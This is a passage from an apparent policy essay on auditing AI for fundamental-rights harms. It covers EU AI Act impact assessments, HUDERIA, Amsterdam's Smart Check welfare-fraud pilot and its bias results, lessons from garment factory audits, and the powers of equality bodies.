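| Human oversight | Whether the responsible staff exist, had training and ever overrule the system | Whether that oversight is enough |
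| What it will do if harm occurs, including how it handles complaints | Whether a test complaint gets an answer | Whether the remedy is fair to the person harmed |

The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update them when circumstances change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Article 27 does not require an outsider to review the assessment, and it sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon its plan to use the system. It also does not require the deployer to consult the people affected or explain why it needs the system.

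The European Union's 2026 amendments allow deployers to cite or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment where those parts already meet a requirement of the rights assessment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine campaigning organisations, warns that some deployers may treat the data protection document as the whole rights assessment. Such documents tend to concentrate on data security and can easily miss harm that does not come from personal data, such as harm from automating a decision that a person used to explain face to face.

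The concern is reasonable, but borrowing from the data protection document could also improve a rights assessment. EU data protection law requires that document to examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27's own list does not mention. Much will depend on the official questionnaire, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft. The Commission could ask deployers in the questionnaire which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

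Deployers may also overlook some rights. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights that the Act identifies and argues that AI can affect others as well. The duty may not apply to some systems at all. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, a report by the EU's rights agency (FRA) based on interviews with AI developers, sellers and users, warns that the Act's broad definitions of AI and of high risk could create loopholes.

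### The HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers a fuller procedure. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. Its method has four parts, according to DataGuidance's summary. An organisation first collects information about the system and its setting, and makes an initial decision about whether AI is appropriate at all. It then engages with people who may be affected, to learn about possible harms and test its own assumptions. Next it assesses the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and finally it plans how to reduce them. The Council of Europe adds repeated reviews because the system and its setting may change.

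Under HUDERIA, an organisation first considers whether to use AI at all, a step that Article 27 omits, and it involves affected people in the process. An outsider could verify that the organisation seriously considered doing without AI, for instance by looking for a comparison of options dated before it signed a contract. The outsider could also ask the people consulted whether the report describes their views accurately. But the method is voluntary. The Council of Europe (2024) calls it guidance without legal effect, and the OECD describes it as flexible and adaptable to different sectors and legal systems. Two organisations could therefore both claim to have followed HUDERIA after doing very different amounts of work.

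Public bodies that want something more specific can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the civil society group ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. It divides the assessment into five phases and includes a questionnaire.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot

Amsterdam had carried out most of these procedures by 2023, when it tested an algorithm on people applying for welfare. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project in detail. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and Amsterdam wanted to show that it could do better.

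The city's caseworkers looked for suspicious applications and passed them to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The new system, Smart Check, would choose which applications to pass on. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

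Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. Its designers chose a type of model that people can interpret. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. The official Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists assessments of data protection, AI risks and human rights. It also describes checks by several employees before any decision, and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

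Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses how the first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations. An application was "wrongly flagged" if the model picked it out but it did not need investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
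| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures make the model look unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth makes it look unfair to Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice was defensible, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant could still fairly complain of unequal treatment even if the city met its criterion. In these figures, about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of each group, a blameless Dutch applicant would face a 26 per cent risk of being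 wrongly flagged, and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 35 per cent risk.

In a trial on real applications, with no consequences for the applicants, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. It then reweighted the training data. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

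The city had presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefits recipients and advocates who advised it on welfare. In March 2022 the council concluded that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The council also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, which gives the city's account. The developers removed age and some other characteristics, then went ahead.

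Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that correcting the model for nationality would not protect migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He also thought it wrong to judge people by the past behaviour of others.

In the spring of 2023, an assessor could have truthfully certified that Amsterdam had assessed the risks to human rights, tested for bias, corrected what it found, and consulted residents. But a certificate stating that "consultation took place" would not have shown that the people consulted had told the city to stop. An auditor should report what participants advised, how the organisation responded, and what reasons it gave.

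The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Using the model also led to more investigations, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to need one than those flagged under the old process. The model probably flagged too many applicants partly because more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. This would not explain why the bias changed direction.

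In the city's more favourable account, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of bias may be compatible. If the model wrongly flagged 200 people, a 22 per cent difference would mean about 110 women and 90 men in groups of equal size. That could easily be due to chance, although nobody had shown that the model was fair. The accounts of performance are harder to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports could not see individual records and relied on totals that the city calculated, some of which did not exactly match the city's earlier figures.

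Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. Staff had wanted another year of testing. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but as of September 2025 its entry still included the claim that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

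Some people who worked on or studied the project regret the decision. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that the city returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. It is right to compare the model with caseworkers, since applicants gain nothing if the city replaces a biased model with equally biased staff. But the comparison supports Smart Check only if the model did better than the caseworkers, and the pilot did not show that. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that her group had always said the old process discriminated too.

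The pilot's most effective safeguard was the live test combined with an official who had the power to stop it. The paperwork helped by recording what the city had promised to achieve. The Participation Council had identified the central problem twenty months earlier, but it could only give advice.

### Factory audits

Clothing companies have had a similar problem for decades. They pay for "social audits", in which auditors visit suppliers' factories to check wages, hours, safety and workers' rights.

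In August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. RINA had used a local subcontractor for the inspection. About three weeks later a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of whom could not escape because windows were barred and exits were locked. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire. A factory needs working exits whatever causes a fire, and the auditors could have seen the bars on the windows even though they could not have predicted arson.

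*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed almost 17,000 factory audits, which give a better picture of how audits usually work than one disaster does. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the same factory before, when they had less training or experience, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. The payment result fits the evidence from Gujarat's pollution auditors, but it doesn't prove that payment changed the findings, since suppliers who pay may run different kinds of factories.

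Social audits also detect some problems better than others. In *Do Workers Benefit from Ethical Trade?* (2007), Barrientos and Smith found that codes of conduct had improved visible conditions such as health and safety, but had done little for freedom of association or against discrimination. An inspector can easily count fire extinguishers, but a worker fired for joining a union is no longer at the factory to be interviewed, and her former colleagues may be afraid to talk about it. Similarly, an AI auditor who reads documents and interviews the vendor's staff does not hear from rejected applicants.

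The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited factories in the building, but the code they used did not cover its structure. After the collapse, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a binding contract that more than 200 brands eventually joined. Brands and unions had equal votes in running it. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their reports. Brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs and stop buying from those that refused to make them. Workers could complain confidentially and refuse dangerous work.

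The unions could also take a brand to arbitration. They did so twice, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. By 2019, factories had fixed more than 90 per cent of the hazards from the first inspections, according to the Accord, although many missed their deadlines. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, and public attention after the collapse probably helped. A Pakistani version of the agreement began in 2023.

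The Accord still relied on technical inspections, but its main advance was giving the people at risk a say in what to inspect and a way to force repairs. An equivalent in Amsterdam might have let the Participation Council help choose the measure of fairness, see the live results, and take the city to arbitration if it broke an agreed limit. Critics could fairly ask who elected the council and whether 15 people should be able to block a system that might help thousands of others. An agreement could partly answer these objections by leaving the final decision to elected politicians, who would have to give public reasons for overruling the council.

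The comparison is also limited because garment workers share a workplace and can organise. People rejected by a hiring tool usually never meet, so they need an institution that can act for them.

### What equality bodies can do

Equality bodies are the best candidates in the EU. Capellà i Ricart describes the minimum powers they have under two directives that member states had to implement by June 2026. People can complain to an equality body free of charge, orally, in writing or online. The body can help them, offer mediation and issue an opinion or a decision. A market surveillance authority, by contrast, treats a complaint mainly as information about a possible breach of the AI Act and does not represent the person who made it.

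Every equality body must also be able to take part in court cases in at least one way. Spanish law lets the equality authority sue on behalf of victims or in its own name, while France's Defender of Rights can only support a case that a victim has brought. Suing in its own name is especially useful in cases about AI, because the body does not need to find an applicant who knows that an algorithm rejected her and can prove why.

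An equality body needs evidence to bring such a case. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains that, originally, authorities that protect fundamental rights and were on their government's official list could demand the documents that providers and deployers must keep under the Act. If the documents were not enough, they could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

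In 2026, the European Union kept the route to testing but changed how equality bodies get access to documents. An equality body now requests them from the market surveillance authority, which must, if necessary, obtain them from the company without undue delay. EDRi objects that this extra step could slow investigations and weaken independent oversight, particularly of systems that police and migration authorities use. The amendment leaves intact any direct powers that equality bodies have under other laws, so its effect will differ between countries.

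With these powers, an equality body, unlike a private certifier, can question whether an employer or a city had a good enough reason for putting people at a disadvantage, represent those people, and ask a court for a binding answer. It also does not depend on fees from the organisation it investigates. But it usually acts after somebody has suffered harm, so it still needs audits to help it decide where to look, and staff who can understand them. Capellà i Ricart reported in 2025 that Spain had set aside €5 million in its 2022 budget for a new AI supervision agency, but that the equality authority due within six months under a 2022 law did not yet exist.
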